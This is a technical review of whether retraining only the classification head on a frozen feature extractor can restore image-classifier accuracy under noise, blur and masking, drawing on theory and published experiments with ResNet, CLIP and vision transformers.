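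An extractor can discard a great deal without raising the Bayes error, as long as it never gives the same features to an input that is more likely a goldfish and one that is more likely a shark. Training on clean images encourages this separation for clean images but not for noisy ones. Rimanic, Renggli and colleagues (2020), in *On Convergence of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Feature Transformations*, illustrate the problem with a function that outputs only whether a point lies inside a circle. If one class is inside and the other outside, the function keeps all the information needed to tell them apart. If the data then shift so that the circle contains members of both classes, the function makes those members indistinguishable.

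Rimanic and colleagues also prove that a small enough shift adds little error. If the old and new distributions differ by at most ε²/(8 ln 2) bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the error added by the extractor grows by at most ε. The theorem guarantees growth below five percentage points only if the divergence is under 0.0005 bits. Image noise causes a much larger shift. In the two-feature example below, the divergence is about 2.8 bits, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee anything.

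A linear head may also fall short of the Bayes limit. Suppose two features each equal +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the class depends on whether the features match. The features determine the class, but a linear head can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a head with one hidden layer can classify all four. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) generalises this by defining information relative to the classifiers allowed to use it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does.

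*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) similarly describes a deep network as one whose later layers add no information but make the classes easier for a linear classifier to separate. But those layers learned to do this on clean images. The advantage of earlier layers in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* suggests that some usable information disappears before it reaches the head after a shift.

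### A worked example with two features

Suppose an extractor produces two features for two equally common classes. The features average μ = (1, 0.5) in one class and −μ = (−1, −0.5) in the other. Within each class, they are independent and Gaussian (bell-shaped), with variances of 0.04 and 0.0625 on clean images. Image noise leaves the averages unchanged but adds 4 to the first variance and 0.0625 to the second. The first feature might respond to fine detail, which noise easily obscures, and the second to broad patches of colour.

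The head computes the score $w_1f_1 + w_2f_2$ and chooses the first class if the score is positive. With $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the variances of the two features, its accuracy is

$$1 - Q\!\left(\frac{w_1\mu_1 + w_2\mu_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2v_1 + w_2^2v_2}}\right)$$

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. The fraction is the average score for the first class divided by the score's standard deviation. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) gives a more general version for data with subgroups. The formula works for any weights, including those fitted to other data, so it can show how a clean head performs on noisy images.

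*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) states the known rule for the best weights, $w = \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where μ lists the features' means and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. When the features are independent, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance. On clean images the weights are 1/0.04 = 25 and 0.5/0.0625 = 8, and the head makes fewer than one error in ten million images.

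On noisy images, this head's average score is still 25 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 29, but its variance is now 25² × 4.04 + 8² × 0.125 = 2,533, of which the first feature contributes 2,525. The average divided by the standard deviation is 29/50.3, or 0.58, and accuracy falls to about 72%. This happens because the head still gives the first feature much more weight than the second, although the first has become very unreliable and the second is still useful.

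Retraining on noisy images gives the first feature a weight of 1/4.04 = 0.25 and the second a weight of 0.5/0.125 = 4. The head now relies mostly on the second feature, and its accuracy rises to about 93%. For these two Gaussian classes, the best linear head is also the best possible classifier, so adding layers, images or epochs could not raise accuracy further.

A better extractor could remove most of the added variance. If its first feature averaged 16 independently noisy measurements of the same quantity, that variance would fall from 4 to 0.25, and a refitted head would reach about 99% accuracy.

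| Extractor | Head fitted to | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | clean images | (25, 8) | nearly 100 | 71.8 |
| Original | noisy images | (0.25, 4) | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Original | half clean, half noisy | (0.49, 5.33) | 99.1 | 93.1 |
| Averaging | clean images | (25, 8) | nearly 100 | 98.2 |
| Averaging | noisy images | (3.45, 4) | nearly 100 | 99.0 |

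The retrained head removes about three quarters of the errors on noisy images, but clean accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 98.8% because the head gives so little weight to the first feature, which is the best evidence in a clean image. Training a linear head by squared error on equal shares of clean and noisy images recovers a little of this loss. That head uses the average of the clean and noisy variances, which raises clean accuracy to 99.1% and lowers noisy accuracy by only 0.2 points. The averaging extractor has almost no trade-off between clean and noisy accuracy, because its first feature remains useful on both kinds of image.

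The table also makes it hard to divide a failure between the head and the features, because the gain from fixing each depends on which is fixed first. Retraining the head first gains 21.5 points, and the better extractor then adds another 5.7. Improving the extractor first gains 26.4 points with the old head still in place, and retraining the head then adds only 0.8. A large gain from retraining the head therefore does not show that the head was the main fault, since the new head may be compensating for noise that a better extractor would have removed.

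In squared-error training, noise in the image penalises each weight differently, whereas equal noise added to stored features penalises all weights equally. Here the penalty is $4w_1^2 + 0.0625w_2^2$, which is 64 times as severe for the first weight as for the second. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) derives the general form, in which the penalty depends on the covariance of the augmented data. This form requires the augmented versions to average out to the original, so it doesn't cover distortions that shift the average features.

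The 93% limit depends heavily on the assumption that the features are independent. Suppose a third feature has the same average in both classes and a clean variance of 0.04, but picks up exactly the same noise as the first. It contains no class information by itself, but subtracting it from the first feature cancels the noise. With the best weights, accuracy on noisy images would exceed 99.9%. Noise moves many of a ResNet-50's features together, so a new head may cancel some of the noise as well as avoid the features it affects most. The example proves that a limit exists, but we can't use it to predict how high the limit is for a real network.

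### How close a trained head comes to the limit

The example assumes that the head knows the exact means and variances. A real head has to estimate its weights from a finite number of images. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, calculate the cost for a simple classifier that averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new one to the nearest average. For two classes with N examples each and d features of equal variance, its error is approximately

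$$Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac1N + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right)$$

where S is the squared distance from either class mean to the midpoint, divided by the variance. As N grows, the error approaches Q(√S), the Bayes error.

When S = 4, the best possible accuracy is 97.7%. With d = 2,048, as in ResNet-50, the formula gives an accuracy of about 72% for 25 images per class and 96.6% for 1,300 per class, as in ImageNet. Real heads have 1,000 classes and features with unequal variances, so these figures are only a guide. They suggest that retraining the head on the full ImageNet set should come much closer to its limit than retraining on a few dozen images per class.

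In the same analysis, Turgeman and Tirer prove that, for this classifier and any finite N, some way of reducing the number of features beforehand lowers the approximate error, which qualifies the claim that processing never helps. Processing can't add information about the class, but it can remove variation that would otherwise cause classification errors. The benefit disappears as N goes to infinity.

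They found a similar pattern in trained networks. In one experiment, they added Gaussian noise to Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and trained an encoder on the noisy images without labels. A small multi-layer head on the encoder's 256 features made fewer errors than a ResNet-50 trained directly on the noisy images and their labels. The advantage shrank when there were many labelled images. A small head on a fixed extractor can therefore classify noisy images very well, but this extractor had learned from noisy images, so the experiment gives little evidence about one that learned only from clean images.

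### Which layer can undo a distortion

The two-feature example treats the extractor as a given list of features. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, analyse a small network with an explicit first layer:

$$f(x) = v^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx)$$

The table of weights $B$ acts as the feature extractor and $v$ as the head. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The network predicts a number instead of a class, and the analysis measures its squared error. The analysis assumes that the pretrained weights $B_0$ and $v_0$ give zero error on the original data.

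Their Proposition 1 concerns distortions that multiply the input by an invertible matrix A, so that x becomes Ax while the correct answer stays the same. Some first layer can always undo such a change. Setting $B = B_0A^{-1}$ gives

$$BAx = B_0A^{-1}Ax = B_0x$$

so the head receives exactly the same features as before, and the old head works without any retraining.

Changing only the last layer sometimes fails completely. Let A = −I, which reverses the sign of every input. If zero stands for mid-grey, this turns a photograph into its negative. Suppose every entry of $B_0x$ was positive on the original data. After the reversal, every entry is negative, and ReLU turns them all into zeros. Every image now has the same features, so any head outputs zero for all of them. This is the most extreme case of the Bayes limit. The distorted image still contains everything needed for the right answer,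 but the frozen first layer erases it.

The proposition shows only that last-layer retraining fails in some cases. If the distortion multiplies every input by a positive constant c, the features are also multiplied by c, and a new head v₀/c corrects the output perfectly. A new head can even correct for the photographic negative if the extractor has enough redundancy. Rimanic and colleagues show that keeping only the positive or only the negative part of a number can destroy all class information, while keeping both parts destroys none. If the first layer contained a reversed copy of each row of $B_0$, those copies would become active on the negative, and a new head could use them. Retraining the head may therefore work for a wide extractor under distortions where it would fail for a narrow one.

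Proposition 2 covers the opposite case, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct answer is multiplied by a number t. The new head $v = tv_0$ always fixes this, while changing the first layer may not. For example, let t = −1 and suppose that every weight in $v_0$ is positive. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so no choice of B can make the network's output negative, even though the correct answers now are. Together, the two propositions suggest retraining the part of the network nearest to the change. Image noise changes the input but not the label, which favours retraining the early layers, and Lee and colleagues' experiments on distorted images also suggest this.

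Proposition 1 does not cover noise, however. Its proof relies on one fixed, invertible matrix, whereas random noise adds a different, unknown pattern to every image. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, so no first layer can recover the original exactly. It can only filter the noise, as the averaging extractor did in the two-feature example, where even the improved network stopped at 99%. The formal reason to expect a limit on what head retraining can do against noise is therefore the Bayes-error argument.

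The mathematics fits some other distortions better than others. Lee and colleagues count some brightness changes and Gaussian blur as invertible linear maps. They note that pixelation is linear but not invertible, because it replaces a block of pixels with one value. Blur can also be irreversible in practice, because it may weaken fine detail so much that rounding to whole pixel values erases it. Mixed distortions are also difficult, since each would need its own inverse and the network has only one first layer. Clean images pose the same problem, because a first layer that undoes a photographic negative would turn an ordinary photograph into one. Proposition 1 does not require the new network to work on both.

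### When changing fewer layers works better

Changing the first layer can fix a distortion, and Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues shows that changing every layer can be worse when there are few training examples. The theorem covers a network with no ReLU and only one feature, so v is a single number and B is a single row. The original inputs cover only some directions of the input space. Half of the new data come from those directions, and half from a few new ones at right angles to them. The same linear rule gives the correct answer for both the original and the new data.

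The proof relies on a result from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022). Each gradient step changes B only along directions spanned by the training examples, so B keeps its pretrained value in any direction perpendicular to all of them.

For instance, suppose there are three directions and the correct rule is (1, 1, 2). Pretraining covered the first two directions and produced v = 1 and B = (1, 1, 0.3), where the 0.3 remains from random initialisation. The new training set has one example in the first direction and one in the third.

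- First-layer tuning keeps v = 1 and changes B to (1, 1, 2). All three directions are right, including the second, which the new data did not contain.
- Full fine-tuning changes v and B together. It fits both examples but ends with v at about 1.48. In the second direction B is still 1, so the output there is 1.48 instead of 1.
- Head retraining can only multiply (1, 1, 0.3) by a constant. The best constant for the two examples is about 1.47, which gives (1.47, 1.47, 0.44) and is wrong in every direction.

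The general proof shows that full fine-tuning cannot avoid this by chance. If v changes, the outputs are wrong in the old directions that the new training set did not cover. If v ends where it started, the length of B must also be unchanged, because gradient descent with very small steps preserves the difference between v² and the squared length of B. The random part of B would then have to start with exactly the right length, which has probability zero.

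Theorem 1 compares first-layer tuning with full fine-tuning and does not cover head retraining; the third result above is an extra calculation. The theorem's main condition is that there are fewer new examples than directions in the original data, so that some directions go unseen. This is far from usual practice. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, far fewer than ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. If the new examples covered every direction, any solution that fitted them perfectly would be right everywhere, and full fine-tuning would lose its disadvantage in this model. Lee and colleagues say that freezing layers helps because target data are limited, and that training more layers is better when data are plentiful.

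Kumar and colleagues use the same mechanism to support nearly opposite advice. They prove that head retraining can beat full fine-tuning on inputs outside the directions of the training data, because fine-tuning changes some features but not others, and the new head cannot suit both. Their proof assumes that the pretrained features are already close to ideal for the new inputs. Lee and colleagues instead assume that the head is already right and the extractor needs to learn new directions. The two results are compatible because both support freezing the part that already works. For noisy images, the case for freezing the extractor depends on how good its features still are, which neither theorem can establish for a real network.

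## Experiments that read class labels from frozen features of distorted images

Researchers have to measure how much class information a real extractor keeps from a distorted image, and they usually do so with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on frozen features. A linear probe trained on distorted images differs from a retrained linear head only in its purpose. Probing studies are therefore the closest published work to retraining the head on noisy images, although most of them use smaller image sets or one distortion at a time.

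### Frozen CLIP and ResNet-101 under masking, noise and blur

The most direct test is in an appendix to *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (Ravula, Jordan and colleagues, 2021). They developed a way of retraining an extractor on distorted images, and in the appendix they tested how well one could do without it. They used ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes with 126,689 training images, and two 101-layer residual networks, one trained on ImageNet's labels and the other taken from CLIP.

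They froze each extractor and trained a linear head for ten epochs on distorted images with their correct labels. They trained each head on one distortion at one strength, then tested it on 5,000 new images with the same distortion. Masking turned randomly chosen pixels black. Gaussian noise had a standard deviation σ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Gaussian blur had a standard deviation of 5 or 9 pixels. Guessing would give 1% accuracy.

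The first two columns of figures below show the results for head retraining, in per cent. The other three show results for networks whose extractors Ravula and colleagues also retrained.

| Distortion | CLIP frozen, new head | ResNet-101 frozen, new head | ResNet-101, every layer fine-tuned | CLIP extractor retrained, clean head | CLIP extractor retrained, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pixels masked | 41.3 | 46.3 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 85.9 |
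| 75% masked | 24.0 | 30.4 | 75.7 | 76.4 | 84.0 |
| 90% masked | 14.5 | 23.1 | 74.1 | 78.1 | 83.0 |
| Noise, σ = 0.1 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| Noise, σ = 0.3 | 25.1 | 50.8 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 81.3 |
| Noise, σ = 0.5 | 7.7 | 25.2 | 71.4 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| Blur, 5 pixels | 51.2 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| Blur, 9 pixels | 22.3 | 45.4 | 68.9 | 73.1 | 77.8 |

A new head does well only under mild noise. At σ = 0.1, between the two mildest levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, heads trained on frozen ResNet-101 and CLIP features both reach about 75% accuracy. At σ = 0.3, between the two harshest levels, accuracy falls to 51% for ResNet-101 and 25% for CLIP. With half the pixels masked, accuracy is 46% for ResNet-101 and 41% for CLIP, and with three quarters masked, it is 30% and 24%.

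When Ravula and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of the same ResNet-101, it classified 75.7% of the images correctly with three quarters of their pixels black, 45 points more than when they retrained only the head. The missing pixels are therefore not the main cause of the retrained head's errors, and information that the images still contain is lost somewhere between the pixels and the head's scores. The gap between the two methods is 8 points for mild noise, 11 for the milder blur and 46 for the strongest noise.

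For the retrained CLIP extractor, Ravula and colleagues made two copies of CLIP. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and processes the clean image. The other, the student, processes the distorted version and learns to produce the features that the teacher produces from the clean one. If K(i, j) is the similarity between the student's features for distorted image i and the teacher's features for clean image j, the loss over N images is

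$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{K(i,i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{K(i,j)/\tau}}$$

where τ, set to 0.1, controls how heavily the loss penalises near misses. This is the cross-entropy loss with clean images in place of classes: the student has to pick out the clean image from which each distorted one came. The method needs no class labels, only clean images and a way of distorting them. Training took 25 epochs.

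The fourth column of figures shows results for this extractor with a head that Ravula and colleagues had trained only on the original CLIP's features of clean images. Under the strongest noise, changing only the head gives 7.7%, changing only the extractor gives 70.5%, and changing both gives 76.2%. Once the extractor has adapted, a new head adds between 5 and 8 points in every row. The clean head has an advantage because the new extractor was trained to imitate the features that head was fitted to. Even so, a difference of more than 60 points between changing only the extractor and changing only the head leaves little doubt that the extractor was the part of CLIP failing under strong noise.

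There is no result for the original extractor with its clean head on distorted images, so we can't tell how much the new heads helped. The 75% at σ = 0.1 could be a large improvement over the old head or almost none.

Comparing the new head with denoising gives an indirect idea of how useful retraining is. Ravula and colleagues cleaned the noisy images with non-local means, an older algorithm that replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar, and passed them to the frozen ResNet-101 with a head trained on clean images. Accuracy was 73.5%, 56.5% and 27.6% at the three noise strengths, against 74.5%, 50.8% and 25.2% for the new head without denoising. Denoising thus did about as well as retraining the head, and somewhat better at σ = 0.3. The new head did better on masked images, where filling in the missing pixels with Deep Decoder, a small network fitted separately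 to each image, gave an accuracy of only 20 to 23%. Ravula and colleagues did not combine the two methods by training a new head on denoised images.

Training only the head works well when the frozen extractor has already learned from distorted images. With 90% of pixels masked, a head trained on the retrained CLIP extractor's features with a tenth of the labels reached 79.9%, compared with 74.1% for the ResNet-101 fully fine-tuned with all the labels. The features were also useful for 100 ImageNet classes not included in this retraining. Under masking of varying strength, a new linear head for those classes reached 80.1% on the CLIP features and 67.5% on the fine-tuned ResNet-101's frozen features. The advantage does not extend to every kind of image or distortion. On noisy chest X-rays, the CLIP features gave 79.7% and the ResNet-101 features 83.5%. An extractor retrained on blur and noise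 was 14 points worse on snow than a ResNet-101 fine-tuned on clean images.

Several details affect how well the first two columns predict the result of ordinary head retraining. Each head handled only one distortion at one strength, and a head that must also classify clean images and other distortions would probably do worse. On the other hand, training lasted about 9,900 updates (ten epochs in batches of 128), and Ravula and colleagues chose their settings from single-epoch trials, so some heads, perhaps CLIP's above all, may not have reached their best accuracy. The paper also does not say whether the batch-normalisation statistics stayed fixed along with the weights. If they shifted towards those of the distorted images, the results probably overstate how well the frozen extractors work.

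Both extractors are also convolutional networks of a kind that is no longer the best available, and newer extractors do far better on ImageNet-C even with heads trained only on clean images. The figures are good evidence that a frozen extractor can be the bottleneck, but they don't reliably show how severe the bottleneck is in a current one.

### What a probe's accuracy can establish

A probe sets a lower limit on the class information in the features but no upper limit, so CLIP's 7.7% does not prove that its features retain almost nothing about the class.

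The reason is a standard inequality. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the class before anyone looks at the features, and let L be the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new images. The loss of any classifier is at least as large as the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. The information I that the features hold about the class therefore satisfies

$$I(Y;\varphi) \ge H(Y) - L$$

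With 100 equally common classes, the label entropy H(Y) is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If a probe reaches a loss of 1.0, the features hold at least 3.6 nats of information about the label. A probe that only guesses has a loss of 4.6, which gives a lower bound of zero, and that bound holds for any features.

Accuracy likewise puts an upper bound on the error rate of the best possible classifier on CLIP's features. The 75.2% accuracy at σ = 0.1 gives a bound of 24.8%, while the 7.7% at σ = 0.5 gives a much weaker bound of 92.3%.

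A probe can miss class information that the features contain. The class may depend on a combination of features that no weighted sum captures, such as whether two features match. The probe may also have had too few labelled images, or too little training to pick up a class signal that is small compared with other variation in the features. Training a larger head for longer on the same frozen features would test these explanations. If a head with several layers reached 60% where the linear one reached 7.7%, that would show the features contained class information that the linear head missed.

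Comparison with full fine-tuning leaves the same ambiguity. At σ = 0.5, the frozen and fine-tuned ResNet-101 differ by 46 points, and the information behind that gap may be missing from the frozen features or present in a form that a linear head cannot read. Retraining a linear head fails in either case, but the distinction matters when deciding whether to try a larger head.

A successful probe proves that a new head can use the class information in the frozen features, but not that the network's original head used it. Retraining the head can repair errors by using information that the original head left unused.

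### Newer extractors

Vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and process them together, have replaced convolutional networks in most large extractors. Liu and colleagues compared the two designs within the CLIP family, whose models share a training method. They distorted each image at five evenly spaced strengths, scaled each version's feature vector to length 1, and found the smallest ball containing all the vectors. The ball's radius is 0 if distortion does not change the features and 1 if it scatters them evenly in every direction. Distortion changed the features of CLIP's transformers less than those of its convolutional ResNets of similar size, for all nine distortions and all three image collections.

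A distortion can move features a long way without reducing what a new head could recover. Suppose a distortion applied the same 90-degree rotation to every image's features. The radius would be 0.71, which is very large, yet a new head with its weights rotated to match would be exactly as accurate on the distorted images as the old head is on clean ones. Conversely, a small movement can destroy the distinction between two similar dog breeds.

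Accuracy under noise has improved greatly as well. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) tested 1,174 published ImageNet classifiers, without retraining them, on images with Gaussian noise of σ between 0.2 and 0.44. The accuracy of a large transformer pretrained on the broader ImageNet-21k collection fell only from 85.8% to 76.6% on all 1,000 classes. The frozen ResNet-101 in the earlier experiment reached 50.8% on 100 classes at σ = 0.3, with a head trained for that noise. The two tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a better extractor with its ordinary head can evidently classify noisy images more accurately than an old extractor with a specially trained head.

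The best evidence on how noise affects the extractor's own training comes from *Ditch the Denoiser* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They used DINOv2's training method, which needs no labels, to train transformers from scratch on noisy copies of the full ImageNet set. Their training runs were much smaller than those for Meta's published DINOv2 models, which were trained on 142 million images. They then froze each extractor and trained a linear head on labelled images with the same noise. For each head, they tried several learning rates and choices of output layer and reported the best result, so poor settings are a less likely explanation here than in the 2021 test.

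The noise had a σ of 100 or 255 on the 0–255 pixel scale (0.39 or 1.0 on a 0–1 scale). It was added before the images were shrunk to the network's input size. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, so the noise was somewhat milder by the time it reached the network.

| Images used to train the extractor | Images used for the head and the test | σ = 100 (%) | σ = 255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | noisy | 70.7 | 51.0 |
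| Denoised, then noisy | noisy | 70.9 | 53.5 |
| Denoised, then noisy with a frozen teacher | noisy | 72.1 | 55.8 |
| Denoised | denoised | 73.1 | 57.2 |

An extractor trained on clean images, with a clean head and clean test images, reached 79.0%. In the second row, Lu and colleagues trained a denoiser on the noisy images alone, used it to produce cleaner copies, trained the extractor on those for 30 epochs, and then restarted on the noisy originals for 70. In the third row, an extractor trained on denoised images also served as a fixed teacher, and the new one learned to match its outputs. (Another table in the same paper gives slightly lower figures for this version, 71.5% and 54.9%.)

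The first three rows use the same noisy images, architecture and type of head, so the differences between them, up to 4.8 points under the stronger noise, come from how the extractor was trained. A linear head trained on the first extractor could not recover those points. Denoising the images for both training and testing gives even better results, presumably because it makes the remaining class information easier to use.

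Training the extractor for longer raised accuracy more than any of these refinements. On a set of 100 classes with 500 images each, at σ = 100, the head on the noise-trained extractor reached 55.4% after 200 epochs of extractor training, 68.4% after 500 and 71.6% after 1,000. The clean equivalent rose from 74.1% to 81.4%, so the gap shrank from 19 points to 10. Low probe accuracy may reflect an extractor that has not trained long enough to handle noise, as well as noise that has destroyed the picture.

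Extractors trained on noisy images still produced useful features for clean ones. On undistorted ImageNet images, features from the extractor trained only on noise of σ = 100 gave 74.1% accuracy, higher than on noisy images and about 5 points below the clean-trained extractor. Features from the extractor trained at σ = 255 gave 61.6%.

The study does not test head retraining, because Lu and colleagues tested the clean-trained extractor only on clean images and never trained a head on its features of noisy ones. The drop from 79.0% to 70.7% reflects both the information lost to noise and the difficulty of learning features from noisy images, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the accuracy of a clean extractor with a retrained head. A small experiment on handwritten digits in the same paper suggests that clean features are a useful starting point. An extractor trained on noisy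 digits for 50 epochs supported 65% accuracy, while one trained on clean digits for 30 epochs and then noisy ones for 20 supported 83%. But the second extractor adapted to the noise, which a frozen one cannot do.

### Input normalisation and the first layers

Kim and colleagues found that CLIP's transformers lose more accuracy under noise than similar transformers trained with labels. They compared eight sets of weights for one architecture within a ranking of 1,174 models. When noise was added, the four trained with labels all rose in the ranking and the four from CLIP all fell. Two of the eight scored 85.1% and 85.3% on clean images, but under noise the one trained with labels scored 74.5% and the one from CLIP scored 67.1%.

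They trace part of the difference to input normalisation, the standardising step that turns a pixel value x into (x − m)/s. CLIP uses values of s of about 0.27, whereas the transformers trained with labels use 0.5. Dividing by a smaller number makes the noise larger when it enters the network. If L is the most that the network can magnify any change in its normalised input, then a pixel change η moves the output by at most

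$$\frac{L}{s_{\min}}\,\|\eta\|$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest of the three colour channels' constants. For equal L, this limit is 0.5/0.261 = 1.91 times as high with CLIP's constants.

The formula alone explains little, though. Dividing by s enlarges the picture's contrast and the noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same and no information is lost. The two networks may also have different values of L. If A is the table of weights in the first layer, that layer computes A(x − m)/s, and doubling both A and s leaves the result unchanged. A network trained with a small s could therefore, in principle, have learned smaller weights to compensate.

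Kim and colleagues fine-tuned several transformers on clean photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds, using different constants, and tested them on noisy images. OpenAI's original CLIP reached 70.2% accuracy with CLIP's constants and 77.3% with s = 0.5. The same change raised accuracy from 54.0% to 75.6% for a CLIP model trained on the public LAION-2B collection, but only from 88.2% to 89.2% for a transformer trained with labels. Results varied by several points between runs, so the gain for OpenAI's model is less certain than the gain for the LAION model.

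Normalisation comes before the extractor, so its constants can be changed without changing any weights. It is unknown whether this would help a frozen CLIP, because Kim and colleagues let the weights adapt to the new constants. A frozen CLIP given s = 0.5 would receive pictures with about half their usual contrast, which might reduce accuracy as much as the weaker noise improves it. Clean accuracy also rose by one to two points in both CLIP examples, so the larger constants may have made fine-tuning disrupt the pretrained weights less. Testing a frozen extractor would take little compute, since each choice of constants would require training only a new head. The constants also don't explain why CLIP did worse than ResNet-101 in the 2021 experiment, since ResNets normally use even smaller ones.

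Kim and colleagues also examined properties that are fixed by the extractor's design and that retraining the head cannot change. They prove that a first layer which smooths the image over k by k pixels passes on noise energy of at most C/k², for some constant C, so doubling the width cuts this bound to a quarter. Such a layer does to real pixels what the averaging extractor does in the two-feature example. However, learned filters do more than smooth, and the simulations that support the theorem's assumption used ideal smoothing filters.

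The pooling step early in a ResNet shows the same effect. It normally keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, and noise pushes the largest value upwards. Averaging k values avoids this bias and reduces the noise variance to 1/k. Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on clean images with each kind of pooling and tested them on noisy images. Averaging raised accuracy from 27.3% to 43.1% on aircraft and from 41.8% to 49.3% on pets, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% on birds.

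Input size also affects how well a model handles noise. The 384-pixel version of one transformer was more accurate than the 224-pixel version on clean images (84.2% against 81.8%) but less accurate on noisy ones (54.9% against 60.9%). A practitioner who plans to freeze an extractor for grainy pictures should therefore compare candidates on noisy images before training any head. Kim and colleagues' measure, the change in a model's rank, is less useful for that choice because models that rank low on clean images have more room to climb. A transformer with 32-pixel patches climbed 506 places under noise but was still less accurate on noisy images than its 16-pixel counterpart (58.4% against 62.2%).

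### Reading from earlier layers

The head can read from a layer before the extractor's last. Odonnat and colleagues found that earlier layers worked better under strong distortion, but they did not settle whether a head trained on distorted images would do just as well with the last layer.

*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* tests that possibility on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, treating each distortion separately. It trains a linear head at each layer of a frozen network on half of the distorted images and tests it on the other half. For ResNet-18, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 6.3 points on average. For a vision transformer, the advantage was 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100-C, the advantage was 1.6 points for the ResNet and −0.2 for the transformer.

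These figures are somewhat too high because the best layer was chosen by its accuracy on the same test images. Picking the best of several layers this way produces a small apparent gain even when no layer is better. With 5,000 test images, chance alone moves each accuracy by about 0.6 points, so much of the transformer's 1.3-point gain could come from this selection, while the ResNet's 6.3-point gain is too large for selection to explain much of it.

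In the setting without target data, where heads were trained only on clean images, a head on the best earlier layer was 2 to 5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than one on the last layer, depending on the network. The transformer was the most accurate network, averaging 71%. On CIFAR-100-C, the gains were 3 points for ResNet-18 and 1 point for the transformer. The researchers still used a separate set of distorted images to choose the layer, so someone without any would have to guess which layer to use.

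The gain with target data resolves the doubt about Odonnat and colleagues' result, at least for ResNet-18. Training the head on distorted images still left a gap of 6.3 points between layers, so a poorly fitted head was not the only problem. The later layers had made class information harder to extract with a linear head, or had removed it. For the transformer, however, a head retrained at the last layer did nearly as well as one at any other single layer.

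Earlier layers often output more numbers, and a linear head with more inputs can fit more patterns. The paper reports similar findings after controlling for this and with non-linear probes. The result with non-linear probes makes it less likely that the last layer held the same information in a form that linear heads could not use.

ResNet-18 gained less from earlier layers with a quarter of the training half, or about 1,250 images per distortion, than with the full half. The gain with the smaller set was 3.6 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.0 on CIFAR-100-C. Because the gain shrank with less data, a shortage of data for the last-layer head does not explain it.

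To explain why later layers do worse, the paper compares the average distance between training and test features with the average distance among the training features. The two distances differ most at the last layer, which means this layer is the most sensitive to the change in images. The detailed results concern faces of under-represented groups, but the paper reports the same pattern for distortions. A related explanation is neural collapse, in which the last layer's features for all images in a class gather around one point late in training. This suits the clean training images but discards variation that a new head might need to classify distorted ones.

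Trying the last few layers when retraining a head takes little extra compute, because a single pass through the extractor produces all their features. The benefit on ImageNet is uncertain because CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide, each head handled one distortion, and the gain almost disappeared for the transformer, which is the more common design today.

Shallow layers are not necessarily robust. Yang and colleagues froze a ResNet-50's shallow layers partway through training because the robustness of these layers appears early in training and then fades. Common robust-training methods do little to restore it, since they mostly improve the deep layers and leave the shallow ones almost unchanged.

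Another version of their method raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%, slightly above the 42.5% from freezing. Both gains are small compared with the 10 points that Rusak and colleagues obtained by training every layer on noise. But they mean that the final weights from standard training, which people usually download and freeze, may not contain the most robust shallow layers that the run produced.

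## Experiments that retrain one part of the network at a time

Ravula and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole ResNet-101 on very noisy images beat training only a new head on the frozen network by 46 points, but that gap does not show which layers had to change. Researchers can test this by keeping the data fixed and varying which layers they train. For image distortions, training the first layers usually works best. However, most of these experiments used small training sets, and several never trained the head by itself.

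### Early experiments

*On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) took small networks trained on clean images and retrained the first layer on blurred and noisy ones, then the first two layers, and so on up to the whole network. Retraining the first three layers gave almost the same error as retraining all four layers of the handwritten-digit network or all five of the CIFAR-10 network. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first three layers are convolutional and the other two make up the head. Retraining only the first three therefore adapted the extractor to the distortion and left the head unchanged, which is the reverse of head retraining.

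However, every run retrained the first layer, so the results show only that retraining the head as well adds little once the early layers have adapted, as in the two-feature example. They don't show how well a new head would work on an unchanged extractor.

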